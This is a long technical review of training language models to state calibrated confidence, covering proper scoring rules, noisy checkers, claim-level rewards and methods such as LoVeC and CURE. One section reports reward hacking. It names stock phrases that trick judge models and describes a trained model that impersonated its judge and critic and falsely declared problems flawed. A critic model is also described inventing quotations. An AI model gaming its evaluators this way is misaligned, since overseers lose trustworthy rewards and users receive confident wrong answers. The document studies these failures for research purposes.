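If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a claim that the model believes with probability p will be labeled true with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and the model does best by reporting that number. A model that is 95% confident does best by reporting 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and one that is certain does best by reporting 0.9. If the designer measures calibration with the same checker, the model that reports 86% looks perfectly calibrated.

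Under RLCR, the best answer stays the same despite random errors, because the chance of acceptance still rises with p. Under the threshold rule, random errors affect when the model should answer. With t = 0.85, the chance of acceptance must be above 0.85, so p must be above about 0.94. If t is above 0.9, the model should never answer.

A designer who knows the error rates can convert the reports after training: (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 gives back 0.95. Alternatively, the program can correct the reward. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, derived a score that remains strictly proper for the truth when only noisy labels are available. It amounts to replacing the label a with

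â = (a − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁)

and paying â · S(q, 1) + (1 − â) · S(q, 0). With 10% errors in both directions, an accepted claim gets â = 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. A true claim stated at 95% then earns 0.11 when the checker accepts it and −1.015 when the checker wrongly rejects it. The average is 0.9 × 0.11 − 0.1 × 1.015 = −0.0025, exactly the Brier reward for a correct label.

The correction makes rewards more variable. It multiplies the difference in reward between an accepted and a rejected claim by 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁), which is 1.25 here and 5 if both error rates are 40%. It also needs good estimates of the error rates. During training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of rejected answers to a small model checker to estimate how many the rule-based checker had wrongly rejected. They warn that GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction when the reward is plain correctness. With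 a confidence reward, the normalisation doesn't cancel it completely, because the correction affects the reward differently at each stated confidence.

### Errors that depend on wording

If some phrases make the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer, a model can learn to use them. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models used as checkers, such as GPT-4o, accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

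Suppose an answer has a 0.2 chance of being right, and the checker accepts all right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The chance of acceptance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and RLCR's expected reward is 0.28² ≈ 0.08. If a persuasive opening gets 50% of wrong answers accepted, the chance of acceptance rises to 0.6 and the expected reward to 0.36. The model therefore gets more reward by persuading the checker. It also gets the best expected proper score by being overconfident, stating 60% confidence when the answer has a 20% chance of being right.

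Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed such exploitation during training at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. For each solution, the judge gave eight sampled verdicts on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of "correct" verdicts. The researchers used reference answers only to measure accuracy and the judge's reliability.

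In a second version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and earned one minus the solver's reward. A third version replaced the judge with the reference answers.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

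With the judge alone, the model began to insert commentary impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of responses contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The model also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight verdicts reduces random variation, but it can't remove an error that all eight share. The models in this experiment did not state confidences, but if they had, a proper score computed from the same verdicts would have rewarded high confidence in the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

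The benefit of adding a critic depended on a word limit. Without one, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic produced false quotations from the solution, which the judge often accepted. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues caution that persuasive arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones in subjects without definite answers. Even on these problems, a designer without reference answers would not have known when to stop training against the judge alone.

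Other judges have failed in similar ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that rewrote prompts to improve a judge's scores. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the program wrapped every explanation in boilerplate containing them. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to write very long replies and to repeat earlier turns. A length-based reward led to other exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on a stronger judge that was not used in training, so a second judge can help detect them.

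Human judges can also be misled. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites research in which models trained on human feedback became more persuasive and led evaluators to accept incorrect answers more often.

### Claims that stay unsettled

A checker may find no source for a claim, or the claim may predict an event that is years away. Leaving such claims out of the score has the same drawback as leaving out vague sentences, because the model gains by moving its doubtful statements to subjects that nobody can check.

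Dropping unsettled claims can also distort the reported confidences. Suppose 70 of 100 similar claims are true, and the checker confirms 40 of the true ones, refutes 10 of the false ones and leaves the other 50 unsettled. The best report is then 40/50 = 80% instead of 70%. The distortion is extreme for forecasts with long deadlines. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2030, it can be settled as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the deadline. If a program scores only the questions settled before their deadlines, every scored answer is "yes" and the best report is 100%.

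Counting unsettled claims as false creates the opposite problem, because the model would learn to understate its confidence about obscure subjects and then to avoid them. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a fact about a little-known person, and the checker finds a source for only 60% of such facts when they are true. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% confidence. Under RLCR, that reward is 0.57² ≈ 0.32, less than the 0.6² = 0.36 for a well-documented claim that has only a 60% chance of being true.

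A better remedy is to send a random sample of the unsettled claims to a more careful checker. If the checker examines one in ten and the program multiplies those rewards by ten, the average reward is the same as if it examined them all, though individual rewards vary more. The sampling must not depend on the stated confidence. Suppose the program checks only claims stated at 80% or more and gives the rest a reward of 0. Under the Brier score, a model that is 90% sure then gets −0.09 on average if it reports 90%, but 0 if it reports 79%. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), a study of how to pay agents who report their own ability, likewise shows that applying a proper score to only some of the agents does not make truthful reporting optimal.

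Even a careful checker won't be able to settle some claims. A designer who writes the questions can discard the unanswerable ones for every response, so the model can't avoid being scored by choosing an uncheckable claim.

### Events with inherent chance

Even a correctly recorded football result may be a poor guide to whether a forecast was good. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess may be correct when a well-supported forecast is wrong. The Brier score is still proper for such events, but it takes many events to show which forecasts are better.

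Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% scores 0.07 better than one of 60% if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so it takes about 340 events before the average advantage is twice its standard error. Sampling more forecasts for the same event doesn't help, because they all share one outcome. A program with access to the true probability could give a forecast q the reward −(q − 0.7)², which would score the better forecast higher every time.

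Levy (2026) simulated this difference in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded a small Qwen model for getting close to the answer. A second treated the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100 rather than 0, and used a single random draw as the target. A third rewarded only the correct format. The share of correct answers was about 0.75 with the true number as the target, 0.65 with random draws and 0.675 with the format reward. The model learned nothing useful from the random draws in this short run of 512 examples, though the gap between 0.65 and 0.675 is too small to show that they did harm.

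Levy then used prices from the prediction market Polymarket as training targets for forecasts of real events. The small model came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but this test measured only agreement with the market. In a separate experiment with final outcomes as labels, the models ended up assigning 50% to every question. Levy later added that GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakened the outcome-based results.

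Models can still learn from single outcomes. Turtel and colleagues report that outcome-based training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B on forecasting benchmarks. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes another project that trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news articles.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied win probabilities during American football games, with the betting market as a reference. Rewarding a model according to the actual outcome worsened its calibration. They attribute this to the noisiness of a single outcome as a target and to training updates that damaged the model's written reasoning. The forecasting survey suggests that such damage could arise when an update based on one result favours reasoning that explains the result over reasoning supported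 by the evidence available beforehand.

Singh and colleagues replaced the outcome with the win rate in comparable past situations. For example, if teams in a similar position had won 70 of 100 games, the target would be about 0.7 whether or not the team in question won. This removes most of the noise, but a win rate of 0.7 from 100 independent games still has a standard error of about 0.05. Grouping situations more broadly provides more games but mixes cases with different true probabilities.

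To protect the reasoning, the researchers either had the model predict without writing any reasoning or applied a gradient mask, which stops the reward from updating the reasoning tokens. With the mask, the forecasts still followed from the reasoning, but this may not hold for every task. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of moral argument, found that answers repeated less of the preceding reasoning when it was masked, and warns that a mask may disconnect the verdict from its stated justification.

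With direct prediction, the 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much more capable model not trained for the task. But the more capable model and a simple table-based estimator both had the same Brier score as the 7-billion-parameter model. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information that none of the three had. The win-rate reward therefore corrected the miscalibration but didn't produce better forecasts than a table. It also needs a large record of comparable past cases, which one-off political or scientific questions lack.

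## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of facts, and a single confidence for the whole text wouldn't tell a reader which ones to check. Rewards for long answers therefore score smaller units. A program that works claim by claim goes through seven steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Make each claim self-contained, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
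3. Get the model's confidence in each claim.
4. Check each claim against evidence and label it.
5. Apply a scoring rule to each pair of confidence and label.
6. Combine the scores into a reward for the answer.
7. Assign the reward to the tokens responsible for it.

The splitting and checking come from measures built to evaluate models, such as FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published in 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against retrieved evidence. Neither measure requires the model to state its confidence.

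### A biography with five claims

Suppose a model writes: "Ferdinand de Lesseps was born in Versailles in 1805. He founded the company that built the Suez Canal and later led a French attempt to dig a canal through Panama. He died in 1890." Everything is correct except the last date, which should be 1894. The program splits the text into five claims, and the model gives a confidence for each. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score, with a further 0.36 subtracted for each claim.

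| Claim | Confidence | Label | Correctness minus Brier | After the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesseps was born in Versailles | 0.70 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Lesseps was born in 1805 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Lesseps founded the company that built the Suez Canal | 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Lesseps led a French attempt to dig a canal through Panama | 0.90 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Lesseps died in 1890 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.52 |
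| Total | | | 3.70 | 1.90 |

Without the date of death, the biography would have earned 2.42. If the model's 40% confidence is well calibrated, including such a date lowers the reward by 0.36 − 0.4² = 0.20 on average, so training should gradually teach the model to leave such dates out.

### How the split changes the result

The same text can get quite different accuracy figures depending on how it is divided. Two of its three sentences are entirely correct, which gives 67%, while counting claims gives 80%, because four of the five are correct. If the program also separates "Lesseps founded a company" from "The company built the Suez Canal", the figure rises to 83%.

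Splitting can also count one mistake several times. If the biography wrongly said that Lesseps was prime minister from 1871 to 1873, the program might extract separate claims that he held the office, that he took it up in 1871 and that he left it in 1873. All three are false because he was never prime minister.

The confidence has to refer to the same unit as the label. If the model gives 70% to the sentence about Lesseps's birth and the program copies that number to both claims in the sentence, the model will look underconfident. If the two claims are independent and equally likely, and the chance that both are true is 0.7, then the chance that each one is true is √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

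Rewriting the claims causes other errors. In one example from *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a user asks how the series "hydrogen, lithium, boron" continues. The model lists the claim "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", which a checker can't judge without seeing the question. In another example, the model reasons only that certain metal bands are known for fast songs, but it lists the claim that one of them is likely to have the fastest, so the label applies to a statement that the model did not assess in its reasoning.

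When the model splits its own answer into claims, as in Liu and Wang's method, how it chooses to split the answer affects its reward. Using a separate program to split the answer removes that choice, but the model can still learn which sentences the program splits in ways that increase its reward.

### Claims that stand or fall together

Suppose a biography of Lesseps makes five claims, each with a stated confidence of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.9. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If they are either all true or all false, perhaps because the model confused Lesseps with a relative, the chance is 0.9. The chance is lowest, at 0.5, if at most one claim can be wrong.

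A reader who wants to rely on the whole biography needs to know which case applies, but scoring each claim separately can't distinguish them. The expected total under the Brier score is 5 × (−0.09) = −0.45 in every case, because expected scores add whether or not the claims are independent. The total has a standard deviation of 0.54 if the claims are independent and 1.2 if they are either all true or all false. Dependence between claims therefore makes the reward noisier but gives the model no reason to report that dependence.

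Conditional scoring can tell them apart. Once the text is complete, the program asks for the confidence in the first claim and reveals its label, then asks for the confidence in the second claim, and so on. By the chain rule of probability,

P(a₁, …, a₅) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(a₅ | a₁, …, a₄).

Under the logarithmic score, the five scores therefore add up to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole pattern of labels. This total is a logarithmic score for a joint forecast, so honest conditional confidences maximize its expected value.

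| Five claims at 0.9 | Each claim scored alone | Each scored given the earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1.63 | −1.63 |
| Stand or fall together | −1.63 | −0.33 |

If the claims are either all true or all false, the model assigns 90% to the first claim and, after seeing its label, 100% or 0% to the other four. The extra 1.30 rewards the model for using the connection between the claims. A model that did this with independent claims would soon assign 100% to a false claim or 0% to a true one and take an enormous penalty.

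This requires an extra query for each claim, and the model has to finish the text before the program reveals any label. Otherwise, it could restate a claim whose label it has already seen. Users don't see labels, so they would still get ordinary confidences at first, but a user who looked up one claim could ask for updated confidences in the others.

### Which tokens get the credit

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose it samples four biographies of Lesseps with rewards of 1.90, 2.42, 1.20 and 0.88. The mean is 1.60, so the biography from the example above has a positive advantage, and the update makes all of it more probable, including "He died in 1890".

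Over many samples, biographies without the doubtful date score higher, and training moves in the right direction. But chance variation in all the other claims adds noise to this signal. In an answer with 20 independent claims, each with a 0.8 chance of being true, the number of true claims has a standard deviation of 1.8. Overstating one confidence by 0.2 lowers the score by only 0.04 on average.

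The designer could give each claim's tokens only that claim's reward, so that "He died in 1890" gets −0.52 and the rest get positive values. However, an early claim can affect later ones. If the first sentence describes the wrong Lesseps, it contributes to the errors that follow.

Confidences are easier to isolate because the program can hold the text fixed, as *Rewarding Doubt* did with short answers, and compare only confidences sampled for the same claim.

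Sometimes the designer doesn't know in advance which tokens determine a reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query with one wrong column, where an existing method credits the whole query, including the mistake. The paper's method runs the finished response through the model in two contexts that differ only in what they reveal about the reward's checker. It then places most of the credit or penalty on the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two.

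### LoVeC: a confidence after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Better Verbalized Confidence in Long-Form Generation*, avoid splitting by scoring whole sentences. Their method, LoVeC, trains a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with evidence from Wikipedia or web searches and rates it from 0 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct). With both numbers divided by ten, a sentence with confidence q and rating f is scored by

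f ln q + (1 − f) ln(1 − q),

and the reward averages a rescaled version of this over all sentences. (The paper's formula has a minus sign before the second term, which would reward confidence in false sentences, but the published code has the correct sign.)

The model does best on average by reporting a sentence's expected rating, which is not quite the probability that the sentence is true. A confidence of 7 could mean that the sentence has a 70% chance of being entirely correct, or that the model is sure the sentence is about 70% correct. A reader can't tell which, and in the second case can't tell which part is wrong.

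Zhang and colleagues say they added secondary rewards, including one for informativeness, to protect the quality of the text. The published code contains no informativeness term. It gives −30 for a missing or invalid confidence and a bonus of up to 1.5 for a correct sentence, while the main part of the reward runs from about −32 to 32. The code also raises the size of this main part to the power of 1.5, which makes it slightly improper. If a sentence is either right or wrong, a model that is 90% sure of it does best by stating about 92%, a difference that hardly matters on an 11-point scale.

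The correctness bonus is far too small to rule out deliberate errors. A false sentence marked 0 earns about 31.6, which is more than an honest sentence earns on average unless the honest one is more than roughly 95% likely to be right. Averaging over sentences also gives the model a reason to write only what it is surest of.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such behaviour and found none. On questions about people, places and other subjects from real chatbot conversations (the WildHallucinations dataset), responses from Llama-3-8B averaged 134 words before training and 131 after GRPO, and their average factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.73. The variety of sentences and vocabulary barely changed, and a manual review of 100 responses per method found no repetition loops or stock templates. But training lasted only one pass through the data, updated less than 1% of the parameters and penalized departures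 from the original model. The model might still exploit the incentives in a longer run. The checks also wouldn't reveal a shift towards true but trivial facts.

The researchers trained only on WildHallucinations. A frozen copy of the model checked facts during GRPO, and GPT-4o checked them during evaluation. On 312 sentences, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating. The table gives the Brier score, a calibration error adapted to graded ratings, and the rank correlation between confidence and rating.

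| Method (Llama-3-8B) | WildHallucinations | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.108 / 0.060 / 0.09 | 0.209 / 0.241 / 0.01 |
| LUQ (compares several sampled responses) | 0.145 / 0.215 / 0.57 | 0.200 / 0.295 / 0.64 |
| Imitation of correct ratings | 0.089 / 0.151 / 0.59 | 0.166 / 0.261 / 0.59 |
| Preference training | 0.063 / 0.054 / 0.62 | 0.092 / 0.061 / 0.67 |
| GRPO with logarithmic reward | 0.060 / 0.082 / 0.63 | 0.101 / 0.111 / 0.69 |

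Preference training used pairs of texts that differed only in their stated confidences, which matched the fact-checker's ratings in one text and were random wrong numbers in the other. It worked about as well as GRPO and needed no fact-checking during training. Both methods were about 20 times as fast as LUQ at test time because they don't need extra samples. Results for Gemma-2-9B were similar, with some exceptions. For example, when the model tagged a fixed text from PopQA, a set of questions about varied subjects, its calibration error after GRPO was 0.181, worse than LUQ's 0.151.

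Unlike the studies of short answers discussed earlier, the project also compared scoring rules within one training setup. On fixed texts, the calibration error was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward, 0.087 with a squared difference and 0.108 with an absolute difference. When the model wrote the text itself, the errors were closer together, at 0.082, 0.093 and 0.104 in the same order. The logarithmic reward had the lowest error in both cases, but the comparison covers only one model and dataset.

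When Zhang and colleagues hid the confidences that the GRPO model had given to earlier sentences, its rank correlation on fixed texts fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They suggest that each confidence acts as an anchor for the next. The model had always seen the earlier confidences in training, so the unfamiliar format may also explain part of the drop.

### CURE: separate training for claims and confidences

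Liu and Wang's method, CURE, scores atomic claims. The model first reasons about what it knows, then lists self-contained claims with a confidence for each. At test time, a program drops claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, and the model turns the rest into prose. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

Training has three stages. In the first, the model imitates about 3,000 correctly formatted examples whose confidences a larger model has corrected using VeriScore's labels. Still in the first stage, a round of GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, verifiable and faithful to the preceding reasoning. The second stage trains confidence, and the third trains factual accuracy.

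Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence together. With z as the label of a claim and ε as a charge, the joint reward was the sum over all claims of

z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε.

About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct. This doesn't maximise the reward, since the best confidence to report for each claim is still its chance of being true. Liu and Wang give two explanations. As training makes more claims correct, high confidence is right more often, so the model increasingly states it for every claim. GRPO also compares whole responses that contain different claims, so differences in correctness obscure differences in calibration. The sizes of the incentives support this. Replacing a false claim with a true one at 99% confidence raises the reward by 1.98, whereas stating 99% instead of 84% for claims that are right 84% of the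 time lowers it by only about 0.02 per claim.

The next table compares several versions on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke factual errors. Every version starts from the model after the first stage.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint GRPO, 4 responses per prompt | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
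| Joint GRPO, 8 responses | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint GRPO, 16 responses | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint GRPO, 16 responses, reweighted Brier | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO for confidence only, reweighted Brier | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Preference training for confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Preference training, then accuracy | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

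The preference training uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. To build each pair, Liu and Wang took the response with the worst Brier score out of four and had a larger model correct its confidences without changing its claims. The two responses differ only in their confidences and the reasoning behind them, so variation in the claims can't obscure the training signal about confidence.

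The method improved the ranking of claims but slightly worsened both the ECE and the Brier score. The way the pairs are built may explain this. The larger model's target is a confidence above 0.8 if the evidence supports the claim, near 0 if it doesn't, and about 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive. So if a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true and its label is clear, the preferred confidence is either above 0.8 or near 0, rather than 0.7. This teaches the model being trained to separate true claims from false ones, but unlike a proper score, it doesn't guarantee honest probabilities.

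The reweighted version of joint training came within 0.5 points of CURE's accuracy and 0.007 of its ECE, and had a better Brier score. CURE was clearly better on AUROC, at 0.667 compared with 0.621. Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight because a model can get a good ECE by always reporting the same confidence.

Two features of the comparison also put the alternatives at a disadvantage. First, reweighting the Brier score makes it improper. The weights are roughly inverse to how often each label occurs, so when 84% of claims are correct, a wrong claim counts about five times as much as a correct one, and the best confidence to report for a claim with an 84% chance of being correct is about 50%. Second, the joint reward adds 1 for every claim. If ε was 0.6, as in the main experiments, a claim with honestly reported confidence added p² + 0.4 to the total on average, so even a claim certain to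 be false raised the total if it was marked 0%.

CURE's last stage trains accuracy with a simpler reward, the sum of z − 0.6 over the claims. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one −0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above 0.6. Liu and Wang apply the update only to the tokens that state the claims. They mask the confidences and the reasoning about them, so this stage doesn't directly train either.

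A response that breaks the format, or whose claims aren't relevant, verifiable and faithful enough, earns −1 in total. Ten claims with a 0.3 chance each would earn −3 on average, so on an obscure subject a malformed response can earn more than a sincere attempt. A designer can fix this small flaw by giving malformed responses a lower reward than any well-formed one can get.

With all stages in place, CURE's accuracy was 84.4% on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies. L2RF, an earlier method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance together, reached 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that the detail and relevance terms are meant to prevent overly short answers. Part of CURE's lead may come from the measurement, because VeriScore extracted the claims from the other methods' texts, while CURE's model supplied its own list. Splitting a text into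 claims differently can change accuracy by several points. CURE also withheld claims below 80% confidence at test time, which may be why training the confidences alone seemed to raise accuracy from 78.1% to 82.5%.

On biographies, CURE was worse calibrated than the original model, with an ECE of 0.189 compared with 0.124, and its AUROC was also lower, at 0.676 compared with 0.691. Liu and Wang computed the original model's confidences for this comparison from its token probabilities. They attribute its good scores to uniformly low confidence on a subject where only 45.7% of its claims were correct. That could explain the ECE but not the AUROC, which depends only on how confidence ranks the claims.

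To check whether CURE gained accuracy by saying less, Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench, which lists reference claims for each question. They varied the training charge from 0 to 1 and the test-time cutoff from 0 to 0.8. A charge of 0.6 gave the best combinations of accuracy and recall. A charge of 1 made the model too cautious, as expected, since even a claim certain to be true then earns nothing. Raising the cutoff at a given charge increases accuracy and lowers recall without retraining. CURE did better than both the original model and L2RF at all workable settings.

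### Why the two projects disagree about GRPO

Liu and Wang conclude that GRPO gives a weak signal for claim-level confidence. But Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to lower the calibration error on WildHallucinations from 0.151 after imitation to 0.082, and to raise the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.63. A correctness reward can't explain the difference, because Liu and Wang's confidence-only version had none and still didn't improve the AUROC.

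Several other differences between LoVeC and CURE might explain their different results. LoVeC used a logarithmic reward, while the confidence-only CURE run used an improper version of the Brier score. LoVeC also scored a few sentences per response with graded ratings instead of a longer list of claims with yes-or-no labels. Neither project tested the other's reward on its own data. The evidence counts against the GRPO setups that Liu and Wang tried, but it doesn't show whether a proper logarithmic score, or several sampled confidences for one fixed list of claims, would have worked in CURE.

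LoVeC's Brier score of 0.060 and CURE's 0.195 aren't comparable either. In LoVeC, 50% confidence earns a perfect score on a sentence that the checker rates 5 out of 10, but it never does in CURE, where each claim is labelled true or false. LoVeC's lower score therefore doesn't show that sentences are easier to calibrate than claims.

Both projects found that preference training works, and it's simpler to run than GRPO. Sentence-level confidence avoids the extra work and errors of splitting answers into claims. It suits a system that only has to flag passages for review, but a user who must know whether the birthplace or the birth year is doubtful needs a confidence score for each claim. CURE also provides better evidence about omissions, since LoVeC's length check can't show whether a response still contains the important facts.

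### Steps without labels of their own

In a mathematical solution, the program can often check the final answer but not the individual steps. Wu and colleagues extended behavioural calibration to this case with a model that divides its final solution into steps and gives each a confidence. The interface highlights steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold instead of deleting them, because later steps may depend on them.

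The reward compares a single combined confidence with the label of the final answer, using the same correctness-minus-Brier formula as for whole responses. One version multiplies the step confidences, which assumes that the steps are independent and that the answer is correct only if every step is. The other takes the lowest step confidence. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence in every step, the product is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, which looks suitably low even though every step is overconfident. The minimum would be that low only if at least one step had a confidence of about 11%.

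The proper score constrains only the combined confidence. Five steps at 90% have the same product as one step at 59% and four at 100%, so the product version rewards both equally. Under the minimum version, the reward doesn't change if the model raises any confidence other than the lowest. The model can learn about the remaining steps only from regularities across many problems.

GPT-5 judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME, the set of very hard mathematics problems:

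| Model | Accuracy of steps | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 55.8% | 0.456 | 0.617 |
| Trained on the product | 49.7% | 0.311 | 0.741 |
| Trained on the minimum | 53.7% | 0.258 | 0.788 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 89.1% | 0.130 | 0.719 |

The minimum was better for individual steps, but the product was better calibrated for whole responses (0.166 compared with 0.220). A good confidence estimate for the final answer therefore does not prove that the estimates for the steps behind it are good. Gemini's lower calibration error came mainly from its high accuracy, since its confidence had little relation to whether a step was correct.

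Wu and colleagues also tried taking each step's confidence from the PPO critic, which had worked well for whole responses. Its value fell when the solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. The critic predicts whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is correct.

### Claim confidences without this training

Such training has to do better than prompting alone. Goren and colleagues compared several sources of confidence for deciding which of the open model gpt-oss-120b's biography claims to make less specific. The model's stated confidences were more useful than token probabilities or the probability it gave to "True" when asked about a claim.

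Single claims are still hard to rank. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested models on tasks where a program can determine the correct label exactly. Many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 on atomic claims but ranked whole lines much better. Since the labels were exact, checker errors can't explain the weak results. CURE's 0.667 on FactBench is in the same range, though the tasks differ.

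Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that leaves the model unchanged. It extracts claims of up to 15 words, scores each one by self-verification and by how often it recurs in other samples, and rescales the scores on held-out data. For GPT-4o on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.006, compared with 0.096 for rescaling whole-response confidences, but the AUROC was also lower, at 0.623 compared with 0.765. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the claim-level ECE was worse than the whole-response ECE, at 0.412 compared with 0.118. When a model has high confidence in a false claim, checking the claim against the model's own judgement repeats the mistake. Abbasli and colleagues recommend using an outside source of evidence for such questions.

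A small audit of biographies shows how much the labels matter. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the 100 claims against Wikipedia and labelled 20 as contradicted. The researchers inspected those 20 and changed 15 to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". This left 83 claims supported, 5 contradicted and 12 with insufficient evidence. The average confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, but five contradicted claims are far too few for a precise estimate.

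In training, those 15 labels would have lowered the reward for claims that the evidence didn't contradict. A designer can run the same kind of audit before training. The model writes a few hundred claims with confidences, and the designer checks by hand every claim the automatic checker rejects and a sample of those it accepts. This measures the checker's error rates and the model's initial calibration.

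## Risk attitudes and the training algorithm

Even with perfect labels, a proper score favours honesty only if the forecaster or training algorithm maximises the expected score itself. People paid according to a score may care more about avoiding a very low payment than about earning a slightly higher one. A training program may clip or rescale the rewards before using them. In both cases, the honest report may no longer be the best one.

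### A curved function of the score

Suppose the reward is 1 − (q − a)², which runs from 0 to 1, and a reward of R is worth U(R) to the forecaster. With a belief of p, the forecaster maximises

p · U(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) · U(1 − q²).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × U′(1 − (1 − q)²) / U′(1 − q²).

The odds of the best report q equal the odds of the belief p, multiplied by the value of a little extra reward when the claim is true divided by its value when the claim is false. If U is a straight line, the two values are equal and q = p. For a risk-averse forecaster, U flattens as the reward grows, as the square root does. When the report is above 50%, the reward is higher if the claim is true, so extra reward is worth less in that case and the best report moves towards 50%.

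With a belief of 0.9 and square-root utility, the best report is about 0.834. That report earns a reward of either 0.972 or 0.304, and the ratio of the marginal utilities at those rewards is √(0.304/0.972) ≈ 0.56. Multiplying the belief's odds of 9 by 0.56 gives odds of about 5, which correspond to 0.834.

A risk-seeking forecaster, for whom U gets steeper as R rises, shifts its report the other way, away from 50%. If U(R) = R², the best report is 3p − 1 for beliefs between one third and two thirds, 100% for beliefs above two thirds, and 0% for beliefs below one third.

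| Belief | Best report, square-root utility | Best report, linear utility | Best report, squared utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 |

Anyone who knows that the forecaster has square-root utility can convert a report of 0.83 back into a belief of 0.9. With squared utility, a report of 100% could come from any belief above two thirds, so the original belief can't be recovered. The LoVeC code has a mild version of this problem because it raises part of its reward to the power of 1.5.

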